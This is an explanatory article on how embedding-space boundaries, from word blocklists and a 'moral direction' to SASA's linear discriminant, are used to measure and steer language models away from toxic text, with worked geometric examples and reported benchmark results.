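# Favourable and unfavourable regions of a language model's embedding space, and the boundary between them, for controlling toxic and harmful text

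## How a language model places text in a space

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It represents text as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which serve as coordinates. Every word and sentence it processes therefore has a position in an embedding space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers who want to control toxic or harmful text have looked for a favourable region of that space, where acceptable text tends to fall, and an unfavourable region, where unacceptable text does. They can use a boundary between the two to sort finished text or to steer a model while it writes. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a boundary from labelled comments and a model's own embeddings. They called their method self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA).

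### Tokens and embeddings

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers fix the list of tokens before training; LLaMA-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has about 32,000. The model stores a table with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector, called the token embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, so "shoot" has the same embedding in advice on portrait photography as in a death threat.

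Each layer of the network then computes a new vector at each position in the text, and this vector also depends on the tokens before that position. Only the vector at the last token can reflect the whole text, so Ko and colleagues use it as their context embedding, a single point representing the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

The numbers that set these positions start out random. Training on a great deal of real text adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Words with similar continuations need similar predictions, and giving those words similar vectors is an easy way for the network to produce them. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) notes that an adjustment for one word carries over to other words with similar vectors. The network in that paper had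 no built-in knowledge of grammar or meaning. Training shapes the embeddings of whole contexts in the same way. "Have a nice" and "Enjoy the rest of your" both lead to "day", so their context embeddings must be alike at least in making "day" likely.

Closeness in the space reflects how words are used, which is only a loose guide to what they mean. "Love" and "hate" appear in many of the same sentences and can be near each other. Training does not guarantee that toxic and acceptable text will end up in separate regions, so researchers had to check whether they do.

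### Directions, hyperplanes and margins

The geometry is easiest to see in two dimensions, where each text is a point on a plane. A polite reply might be at (4, 2) and an insult at (3, −1). A direction is an arrow, such as w = (3, 4), which points three steps right and four up. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. The dot product of w with the reply is 3×4 + 4×2 = 20, and with the insult it is 3×3 + 4×(−1) = 5. A dot product is large when the point is far in the arrow's direction, zero when the point is at right angles to the arrow, and negative when the point is behind the arrow.

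All the points whose dot product with w equals 10 form a straight line through (2, 1), at right angles to w. In three dimensions the same condition gives a plane, and in 300 dimensions a flat surface of 299 dimensions. The general name for such a line, plane or surface is a hyperplane. It divides the space into two half-spaces, and here the reply (dot product 20) falls on one side and the insult (5) on the other. A hyperplane used to sort points into classes is called a decision boundary.

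To get a distance, subtract the 10 and divide by the length of w, which is 5. The reply comes out at (20 − 10)/5 = 2 and the insult at (5 − 10)/5 = −1. This signed distance is the margin. Written generally, as Ko and colleagues use it:

margin(x) = w · (x − b) / ‖w‖

Here x is a context embedding, b is a point on the boundary and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The margin is positive on the non-toxic side.

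The sign of a margin is more reliable than its size. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that stretching and skewing the space of context embeddings leaves every prediction unchanged if the vectors for output tokens undergo a compensating change. Training therefore does not determine distances in the space. If the boundary is transformed along with the space, each text stays on the same side and the texts keep their order by margin. The unit of distance changes, however, so a margin of 2 in one model may not be comparable to a margin of 2 in another.

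Ko and colleagues call the two sides of their boundary the toxic and non-toxic "subspaces", by which they mean half-spaces. In linear algebra, a subspace is the span of a few directions, meaning every vector that can be made by scaling those directions and adding them up. Multiplying any vector in a subspace by −1 therefore gives another vector in the same subspace. The favourable half-space in the example is not a subspace, because it contains (4, 2) but not (−4, −2), which has a margin of −6. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) uses the word in the strict sense, defining a subspace by a set of k unit vectors at right angles to one another. When k = 1, the subspace is a single direction.

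People use a half-space to check which side of the boundary a text is on, and a span to measure how much of a vector lies in it, which they can then remove. For the reply at (4, 2), the part along w is (2.4, 3.2), and removing it leaves (1.6, −1.2). The same operation moves the insult to (2.4, −1.8). Both points now have a margin of exactly −2, so the boundary no longer separates the reply from the insult.

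### The linear representation hypothesis

A flat boundary can separate acceptable text from toxic text only if the two differ along some direction in the space. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general conjecture that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal space.

The idea of placing text in a space grew out of word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and landed very close to "queen", as if one fixed step led from male to female words. The same method correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical puzzles such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Accuracy also depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known later set of word vectors, scored 75%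 on some analogy questions and under 30% on a larger collection.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied gender more closely, using 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. They took ten pairs such as she/he and daughter/son and found that the differences were not parallel, partly because some words have other uses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), but one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. When they placed occupations along the line from "he" to "she", nurse and receptionist were near the "she" end and captain and philosopher near the "he" end. These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes. A direction learned from text therefore reflects the habits of the people who wrote it as well as dictionary meaning, and there is no reason to expect a direction for toxicity to be less affected by those habits.

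Park and colleagues distinguish three claims that share one name. The first is that the differences between paired expressions all point the same way. The second is that a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones. They prove that the claims are connected under certain assumptions and find supporting evidence in LLaMA-2 for concepts such as male/female and English/French. A boundary used only to sort text relies on the second claim, while a method that edits the model's vectors also needs the third. Park and colleagues also note that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to detect that as well.

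*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of language, that learning to predict the next token produces these directions. Lee and colleagues object that people cite such proofs for a network's middle layers, although the proofs cover only the last layer. This objection does not apply to SASA, which uses the same vectors from which the model computes its predictions.

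The hypothesis that every concept is a direction is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name "linear representation hypothesis" covers a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues want every claim tied to a particular model, a place inside it, a definition of the concept and a dataset. That seems right for toxicity, because a boundary that works in one model with one set of labels is evidence about that combination. Directions can also interfere with each other. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the idea that networks fit in many concepts by using directions that are almost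 at right angles.

### Picking the next token

The context embedding also determines what the model writes next. The model takes the dot product of this embedding with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the results are called logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the text so far is "You are such a" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits of 2 for "friend", 1 for "star", 0 for "fool" and −1 for "teapot". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

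*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that searching for the most probable text, for example by always taking the top token, leads to bland writing and endless loops. Drawing at random from the full list can produce nonsense, because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. The paper proposes top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to total 100%, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9, "friend" and "star" total only 88%, so "fool" is also kept and "teapot" is dropped. After rescaling, the three remaining tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

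Top-p filters tokens by probability alone, so the insult stays in the set. The set can hold anything from one token to about a thousand; *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language*, MIT's 2025 account of SASA, gives a figure of roughly ten. A list that short makes it practical to check each candidate against a boundary before the model selects one.

### Scoring toxicity and fluency

Most detoxification papers use a test that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing equally from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves are the prompts, of which 21,744 are toxic and 77,272 are not. A model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic classifier scores each one for toxicity.

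That classifier is the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, where toxicity means a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic above 0.5. From the scores come two measures:

- Average maximum toxicity takes the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these over all prompts.
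- The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations crosses the cut-off.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they suggest more toxicity than a typical output contains. In Gehman and colleagues' test, GPT-3 had a toxic rate of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts, meaning that half of those prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, fewer than three continuations in a hundred would be toxic.

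A model could get a very low toxicity score by writing only full stops, so papers also report perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, usually a larger one than the model under test, predicts a text. A value of 7 means that the uncertainty in its predictions was, on average, equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Researchers treat lower values as a sign of more fluent text, but this works only up to a point, because repetitive loops also have very low perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good output should have a perplexity close to that of human writing.

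The toxicity score is hard to interpret. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) interprets a score of 0.6 as six out of ten raters calling the text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject such readings. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score expresses the classifier's confidence under that assumption, not how severe the toxicity is or how many people would agree. The classifier is also less accurate on text generated by language models, which is what detoxification papers use it to score. Gehman and colleagues found that its scores correlated with their own judgements at 0.83 for human text but 0.65 for text from GPT-2.

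Scores have also shifted over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version reduced the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. Two papers from different years may therefore report different scores for the same model only because the classifier changed.

Jigsaw will keep Perspective active until 31 December 2026 but offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. No single successor has replaced it. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI has a free moderation service, but the model behind it can change without notice, a problem Perspective also had. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that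 classify text according to a written policy, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of discussion software, users recommend general-purpose language models to each other. Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier combines a fixed, citable version with a clear statement of what it measures. They have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare new tools with Perspective.

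## Sorting single words and sorting phrases in context

Before drawing a boundary, researchers have to decide whether it will sort single words or longer pieces of text. If it sorts the vocabulary, each word is labelled acceptable or unacceptable wherever it appears. This takes little computation because the words are sorted once, before the model writes anything, but "shoot" gets the same label in photography advice as in a death threat. Sorting phrases or whole texts requires finding a position in the embedding space for each new one.

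### Lists of banned words

One way to sort the vocabulary is by hand, with a list of banned words. Gehman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, using a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords. Before GPT-2 picked each token, they set the probability of every listed word to zero. On toxic prompts, the average maximum toxicity fell only from 0.75 to 0.68, and the toxic rate fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

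They also tried a softer method called vocabulary shifting, which gives each token a degree of toxicity. From labelled web documents they learned how strongly every token in GPT-2's vocabulary is associated with toxic and with non-toxic text, and they added a term to each token's logit:

new logit = old logit + β (W · t)

Here W holds the token's associations, t encodes toxicity and non-toxicity, and β, set to 3, is the strength of the adjustment. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies a token's probability relative to the others by about 2.7, so non-toxic tokens become more likely and no token becomes impossible. The results were close to the word filter's, with 0.70 on toxic prompts and 0.46 on non-toxic prompts, where the filter scored 0.48. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) objects that scoring individual tokens has much the same fault as a word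 list, because each token keeps its good or bad connotation in every context.

Word lists also block a lot of harmless text. The clearest evidence comes from C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers dropped every page containing any word from a blocklist originally written to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the dropped documents and grouped them into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations than mentions of racial and ethnic groups, and some of the dropped pages simply discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

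The blocklist also removed some varieties of English far more often than others. An automatic classifier, trained on tweets, labelled each document by dialect. The blocklist had excluded 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One problem is that a word's offensiveness depends partly on who uses it. Some Black speakers have reclaimed a slur that would be more offensive from a white speaker, and a blocklist can't distinguish the two uses. The paper recommends against using blocklists to build training data.

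A different list would make different mistakes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the C4 list and a list derived from the hate-speech database HateBase to web pages from August 2024. The most frequent matches for the C4 list included "sex", "porn" and "nude". Those for the HateBase list included "slave" and "married to", so a sentence about who someone's husband was could count as harmful. Both lists removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men.

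Word lists also miss sentences that use only ordinary words but have a harmful meaning. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this example: "The vast majority of [group] are poor because they don't value education." The example comes from *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of 274,186 machine-written toxic and benign statements. Because 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity, slur or swearword, a word list would miss almost all of the toxic ones.

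Deployed systems can have the same weakness. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic moderator of the streaming site Twitch. The auditors took 110 offensive but slur-free texts that AutoMod had missed and replaced group names with slurs for the same groups. They concluded that AutoMod relies heavily on slurs as a sign of hate and handles context poorly.

### The moral direction

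Schramowski, Turan and colleagues moved from words to phrases in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022). They describe a "moral direction" in a language model's embedding space, running from things people should not do to things they should. They used BERT, which Google trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. BERT uses the text on both sides of a word, and an extension called SBERT pools its token vectors into one vector for the sentence. "Killing time" and "killing people" therefore get different positions, although they share a verb.

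An earlier method from the same research group measured how close a question such as "Should I kill people?" was to "Yes, you should" and to "No, you should not", and took the difference as a moral score. This worked for single verbs, but every judgement depended on a question and a pair of answers. For the new method, the group borrowed from Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on the gender direction. That work started from differences between pairs such as she/he, but actions do not come in natural pairs, so the group started from a list of verbs.

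The paper's supplement lists 64 verbs (the main text says 54), including friendly actions such as "thank" and "hug", harmful ones such as "murder" and "slander", and a mix of others such as "eat", "travel", "lie" and "go". Schramowski and colleagues put each verb into ten questions, including "Should I lie?", "Is it okay to lie?" and "Is it polite to lie?". They embedded the questions with SBERT and averaged the ten vectors to get one point per verb, then applied principal component analysis to the points.

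Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out. It first subtracts the average of the points, so that they are centred on zero. It then finds the vector w, of length 1, along which the points have the greatest variance:

maximise (1/n) Σ (w · (xᵢ − x̄))², subject to ‖w‖ = 1

Here xᵢ is the position of one verb, x̄ is the average position and n is the number of verbs. The solution is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

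Suppose that in two dimensions "thank" is at (4, 3), "murder" at (−4, −3), "go" at (−1.5, 2) and "become" at (1.5, −2). Their average is zero. The first principal component is (0.8, 0.6), and the dot products of the four verbs with it are 5, −5, 0 and 0. The second is (−0.6, 0.8), and the dot products with it are 0, 0, 2.5 and −2.5. The squared dot products sum to 50 for the first component and 12.5 for the second, so the first accounts for 80% of the variance.

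The first component follows the largest difference among the chosen points, whether or not that difference is moral, and here the researchers deliberately chose verbs from both moral extremes. The component's sign is also arbitrary. The vector (−0.8, −0.6) would fit the four points equally well, so a person has to decide which end is the good one.

For the real verbs the first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance. The paper calls this the majority, but it is about a quarter, though a larger share than any other component had. The second and third components had almost no correlation with people's moral judgements (0.03 and −0.01), so Schramowski and colleagues kept only the first and called it m. The score of a phrase with embedding u is

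score(u) = u · m

divided by the size of the most extreme score, that of "kill people", so that scores run from −1 to 1. The phrases that score exactly 0 form a decision boundary at right angles to m. "Congratulate" and "welcome" landed near the positive end, "slaughter" and "destroy" near the negative end, and "dream" and "go" in between.

### Comparing the direction with people's answers

Schramowski and colleagues put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Some were about a verb alone ("kill"), but most added a context ("kill time"). They then put the same questions to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the answers of 234 participants from ten countries. An action's human score was 1 if everyone said yes to it and −1 if everyone said no.

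BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79. The scores therefore account for about 61% of the variation in the students' answers, which is a lot for a single direction. But many of the questions used verbs that were also used in the principal component analysis, including "kill", "steal", "help" and "eat". The harder part of the test is adjusting the score correctly when the context changes the verb's meaning.

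To test how much the choice of verbs mattered, they repeated the analysis with three sets of 64 verbs drawn at random from the thousand most common in English. The correlations with the students' answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. Two of the three sets still captured something moral, so the difference between good and bad actions must be fairly prominent in BERT's space, but it is not reliably the largest difference. A new set of clearly good and clearly bad verbs, none of them from the original list, gave a first component that correlated with the original one at 0.92. The exact verbs therefore matter little as long as someone has already sorted them into good and bad, and this sorting largely takes the place of the labels used in other methods.

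The choice of encoder also matters. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, an earlier Google model, the first component accounted for only 12.11% of the variance and the second 7.86%, and the researchers could not identify a clear single direction.

A further test used pairs of sentences from an existing dataset on commonsense morality. In one pair, a person shoots at a paper target or at another person. In another, the narrator hides because of a game of hide-and-seek or because a partner is angry about being cheated on. The moral direction gave the better action the higher score in 84.16% of 966 pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the direction can respond to context, but weaker evidence for a boundary, because ranking two sentences does not require a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable.

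### Phrases that the direction gets right and wrong

The published scores for single phrases are more revealing than the correlations.

| Phrase | Moral direction | 29 students | 234 online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
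| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

A word list must either ban "killing" or allow it, so it cannot separate "killing time" from a harmful phrase that contains the same word. The moral direction puts the two phrases far apart and on the correct sides of zero.

The scores for helping are less convincing. Both groups of people rated helping old people 1.5 points above helping a thief, on a scale spanning only two points, but the moral direction separates them by 0.3. BERT's word predictions are not much better. For the missing word in "Helping old people is a ... behaviour", it gave "dangerous" a higher probability than "good".

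Eating meat scored −0.6, almost the same as eating humans. This put it in the unfavourable region, although the students were evenly split on it and the online participants mostly approved of it. The two groups differed by 0.8, so no single score could have matched both.

The gun phrases show a more specific error. Adding "to defend myself" raised the human score in both groups, since people treat self-defence as a justification, but lowered BERT's score from −0.4 to −0.7. BERT's score seems to reflect the added words' association with violence, even though they made the phrase more acceptable to people. Schramowski and colleagues report a related problem with negation and warn against using the scores as moral advice.

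### Filtering GPT-2's next word

The researchers then used the moral direction to control GPT-2. At each step, GPT-2 proposed a short list of candidate tokens, after the usual filtering by probability. The researchers added each candidate to the whole text so far, embedded the result with SBERT and computed its moral score. They removed candidates that scored below a threshold t, and GPT-2 drew its next token from the rest. The filter always kept at least five candidates to avoid running out of words.

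The favourable region then contains every text with a score of at least t. Raising t slides the hyperplane along m without turning it, so the region shrinks and the filter becomes stricter. They tried a threshold of −0.5 to exclude only the worst topics, such as murder. They also tried 0, to exclude everything negative, including lies, and 0.5, to push the text towards positive topics. GPT-2 on its own completed a prompt ending in "someone being an" with an insult. With t = 0 it wrote "employee or contractor", and with t = 0.5 it wrote "angel in my life".

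On the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the average maximum toxicity was 0.39 with t = 0, compared with 0.68 for the word filter. This comparison overstates the moral direction's advantage because the two results start from different GPT-2 set-ups. The word filter's figure comes from Gehman and colleagues' set-up, where unfiltered GPT-2 scores 0.74 in Schramowski and colleagues' recalculation. For their own filter, Schramowski and colleagues had GPT-2 sample from a longer list of candidates, so that enough would remain after filtering. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 0.66 in that set-up. They also generated ten continuations per prompt instead of 25, which tends to lower the maximum toxicity.

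| Method, on toxic prompts | Average maximum toxicity: GPT-2 alone | With the method | Toxic rate: GPT-2 alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Moral direction, t = −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Moral direction, t = 0 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Moral direction, t = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Measured from the right baselines, the word filter lowered the score by 0.06 and the moral direction lowered it by 0.27. Scoring phrases still works much better. On non-toxic prompts, the word filter with t = 0 reduced the toxic rate from 0.29 to 0.07.

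Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 made almost no further difference on toxic prompts. One likely reason is that the filter always keeps at least five candidates. Few continuations of a hostile opening will score above 0.5, so the filter keeps the five best, however low they score. The results table does not include perplexities, so it does not show how much the stricter settings reduce fluency.

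The filter works with any model that exposes its candidate tokens, because the boundary is in BERT's embedding space, not the generating model's. But BERT has to embed every candidate continuation at every step. The moral direction also measures something broader than toxicity. A strict threshold could block a polite sentence about stealing because stealing is wrong, even though the sentence is not toxic.

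### Whole texts and the words that mislead classifiers

The toxicity scores for both filters came from the Perspective API. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial moderation services and found that Perspective and Microsoft's service handled implicit hate speech worst. The GPT-2 results are therefore mostly evidence about openly toxic wording. The scores might hardly show whether the moral direction also prevented sentences like the one about education.

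A classifier can judge whole texts and still behave rather like a word list, as the services in that audit did. They relied too much on the names of groups, so they flagged harmless statements about those groups. When they missed hateful statements, they had often given too much weight to positive words such as "brave", "strong" and "respect".

Offensive words do not explain every mistake, however. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would flag harmless comments as toxic. The model was less likely to flag comments without offensive terms, but such comments still made up about half of its false alarms. Removing a classifier's bias against swearwords would not prevent those false alarms.

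### Labelling a word by its effect on the sentence

Later research has returned to labelling single tokens, but now in context. The aim is to identify which words make a particular sentence toxic or harmful, so the same word can get different labels in different contexts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classified tokens in context to remove medical text from a model's training data. A token such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the words before or after it can show which. They therefore trained one small model to process text from left to right and another from right to left, joined the two vectors for each token and fitted a linear probe to the result. Their labels also cover whole phrases, so all three words in "insert the catheter" count as medical, although "insert" and "the" are harmless elsewhere.

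Filtering tokens in this way removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Toxicity may be harder to filter. Rathi and Radford point out that the words of a toxic text also appear in harmless contexts in a model's training data, whereas much medical vocabulary is specific to medicine. Their labels also suit finished text better than text still being generated, because the words after a token don't exist yet when the model chooses it.

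A token's score can be misleading even when it takes account of context. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on the internal vectors of a Llama model, one for each kind of harm, and used them to score words in prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The probe for employment scams gave 0.96 out of 1 to "stopped", 0.94 to "say" and 0.93 to "top". The probe for weapons gave 0.94 to "the". A high score on "the" may be a response to the words before it rather than a sign that the word itself is harmful, or it may be noise, as each probe learned from only ten harmful and ten safe prompts.

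A more direct way to find the responsible words is to take each one out and see what changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, let a model continue a prompt by up to 20 tokens and used a toxicity classifier to score the whole continuation. They then removed or masked one token at a time and scored the text again. A token counts as toxic if

s(y) − s(y without the token) ≥ δ

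where s(y) is the score of the full continuation, between 0 and 1, and δ is a threshold that they set at 0.5. Suppose a continuation scores 0.95. If it scores 0.10 without the word "idiot", the drop is 0.85 and "idiot" gets the toxic label. If it scores 0.93 without "you", the drop is 0.02 and "you" does not. The same word could escape the label in a sentence that quotes an insult in order to object to it, provided that the classifier gives that sentence a low score to begin with.

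Singh and colleagues use these labels to find directions that they then remove from the model's vectors. Varying δ from 0.3 to 0.8 changed the final toxicity by at most 0.3 percentage points. But the labels inherit every bias of the classifier, since a token counts as toxic whenever the classifier responds to it strongly enough.

Removing one token at a time can also miss harmful words. If a sentence contains two insults, either one may keep the score high when the other is removed, and then neither gets the label. The sentence about education is harder to handle because its harm comes from the claim its words make together, and there may be no single word whose removal would lower the score by 0.5.

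## Drawing the boundary from labelled examples

The moral direction came from 64 verbs that someone had chosen and, in effect, sorted into good and bad. A researcher with a large collection of labelled texts can instead calculate the boundary from the labels. Ko, Chen and colleagues did this with about two million online comments in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2025), the published version of their paper on SASA. They ran each comment through the language model, recorded its context embedding and used a formula to find the boundary, so they didn't have to train a second model.

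### From two clouds of points to a hyperplane

The formula models the non-toxic and toxic comments as two clouds of points in the embedding space, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that is densest at its average and thins out in every direction. The averages are μ₁ for the non-toxic cloud and μ₂ for the toxic. A covariance matrix, Σ, describes how widely a cloud spreads in each direction and which coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Ko and colleagues assume that both clouds have the same Σ, so the clouds differ only in position. To estimate Σ, they subtract the class average from each embedding and compute the covariance of all the differences.

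Under these assumptions, the density of class k at a point x is proportional to

exp(−½ Dₖ), where Dₖ = (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

Dₖ is a squared distance from x to the average of the class. Because of the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹, a step counts for less in a direction where texts vary widely. If the two classes are equally common, the best guess is the class with the higher density at x. The logarithm of the non-toxic density divided by the toxic density is

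log ratio = ½ D₂ − ½ D₁

Multiplying out D₁ and D₂ gives the same term, xᵀΣ⁻¹x, in each, and the two cancel. No squares of x remain, so the points where the log ratio is zero form a flat surface:

log ratio = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)

Ko and colleagues define

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

which makes the log ratio equal to 2w · (x − b). The verdict is the sign of w · (x − b), positive for non-toxic and negative for toxic. The factor of ½ in w has no effect on the verdict or on the margin, which divides by the length of w.

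Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis. No other rule makes fewer mistakes if its assumptions hold. But if the embeddings of toxic comments are spread differently from those of non-toxic ones, the squared terms do not cancel and the best boundary is curved. Ko and colleagues chose their model partly to reduce computation.

### A worked example

Suppose the space has two dimensions, with μ₁ = (2, 1) and μ₂ = (0, −1). Both classes have a variance of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then means dividing the horizontal coordinate by 2 and the vertical one by 0.5. The difference between the averages is (2, 2), so

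w = ½ × (2/2, 2/0.5) = (0.5, 2) and b = (1, 0)

A new text at x = (3, −0.6) has x − b = (2, −0.6). Its score is 0.5×2 + 2×(−0.6) = −0.2, which puts it in the unfavourable region.

A simpler method ignores Σ and uses the difference of the means, (2, 2), as the direction, with the same midpoint. The score is then 2×2 + 2×(−0.6) = 2.8, which puts x in the favourable region. In ordinary distance, x is much closer to the non-toxic average than to the toxic one. But texts in this example vary less vertically than horizontally. The point x is 1.6 below the non-toxic average, or about 2.3 standard deviations. It is almost level with the toxic average and 3 to the right of it, which is only about 2.1 standard deviations. The squared distance is D₁ = 5.62 from the non-toxic average and D₂ = 4.82 from the toxic average, so x is slightly closer to the toxic average when Σ is taken into account.

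If the clouds really had these shapes, the Gaussian rule would misclassify about 6% of texts and the difference of means about 10%.

### Learning from preferences

Some datasets have no labels for single texts. They contain two responses to each prompt, and people have marked the one they prefer. For such data, Ko and colleagues subtract the embedding of the less preferred response from that of the preferred one. They call the average of these differences μ and their covariance Σ, and set

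w = Σ⁻¹μ

For two new responses with embeddings u and v, the classifier predicts that people will prefer u if w · (u − v) is positive.

This is the earlier formula in another form. The differences average μ when subtracted in one order and −μ when subtracted in the other. Half the gap between those averages is μ, and their midpoint is zero, so b disappears. Subtraction also removes anything that adds the same vector to both responses, such as the topic of the prompt. But the resulting classifier only ranks responses. If both are abusive, it still picks one, because it has no threshold for rejecting them both.

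### When one class is more common

The midpoint b is the best place for the boundary only if toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common. They were not in Ko and colleagues' training data, which held 1,401,758 non-toxic and 597,754 toxic comments, with any toxicity rating above zero counting as toxic. Bayes' rule corrects for unequal classes by adding the logarithm of their ratio:

log-odds of non-toxic = 2w · (x − b) + log(N₁/N₂)

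Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of non-toxic and toxic texts, and the added term is log(1,401,758/597,754) = 0.85. For the example text, 2w · (x − b) is −0.4, so the total is 0.45 and the text is now classified as non-toxic. The probability that x is non-toxic rises from 40% to 61%. The hyperplane keeps its direction but moves towards the toxic average.

The ratio should come from the texts that the boundary will classify, which may be unlike the training data. If only one text in a hundred is toxic, the added term is 4.6, and a text has to be far into the toxic side before the rule rejects it.

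Counting errors in this way treats every error as equally bad, and an operator may disagree. If missing a toxic text is twice as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the operator should subtract log 2, or 0.69, and x becomes unfavourable again. With the training data's proportions, the plain midpoint is right for an operator who thinks missing a toxic text is about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. That position is defensible, but Ko and colleagues do not argue for it.

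The correction matters for sorting finished texts but doesn't affect SASA's choice of the next word. That choice depends only on how the candidates' margins compare, and moving the boundary changes every margin by the same amount.

### Other linear classifiers

Several other methods also produce a hyperplane from labelled embeddings. They differ in what they assume about the texts and in what they optimise.

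| Method | Assumption | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian rule | Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance | The share of correct verdicts, if the assumption holds |
| Difference of means | None for the direction itself; it gives the best verdicts if the classes are Gaussian and spread equally in all directions | The gap between the two classes' average scores, for a direction of fixed length |
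| Logistic regression | The log-odds of a label change linearly with position | The probability of the labels in the training data |
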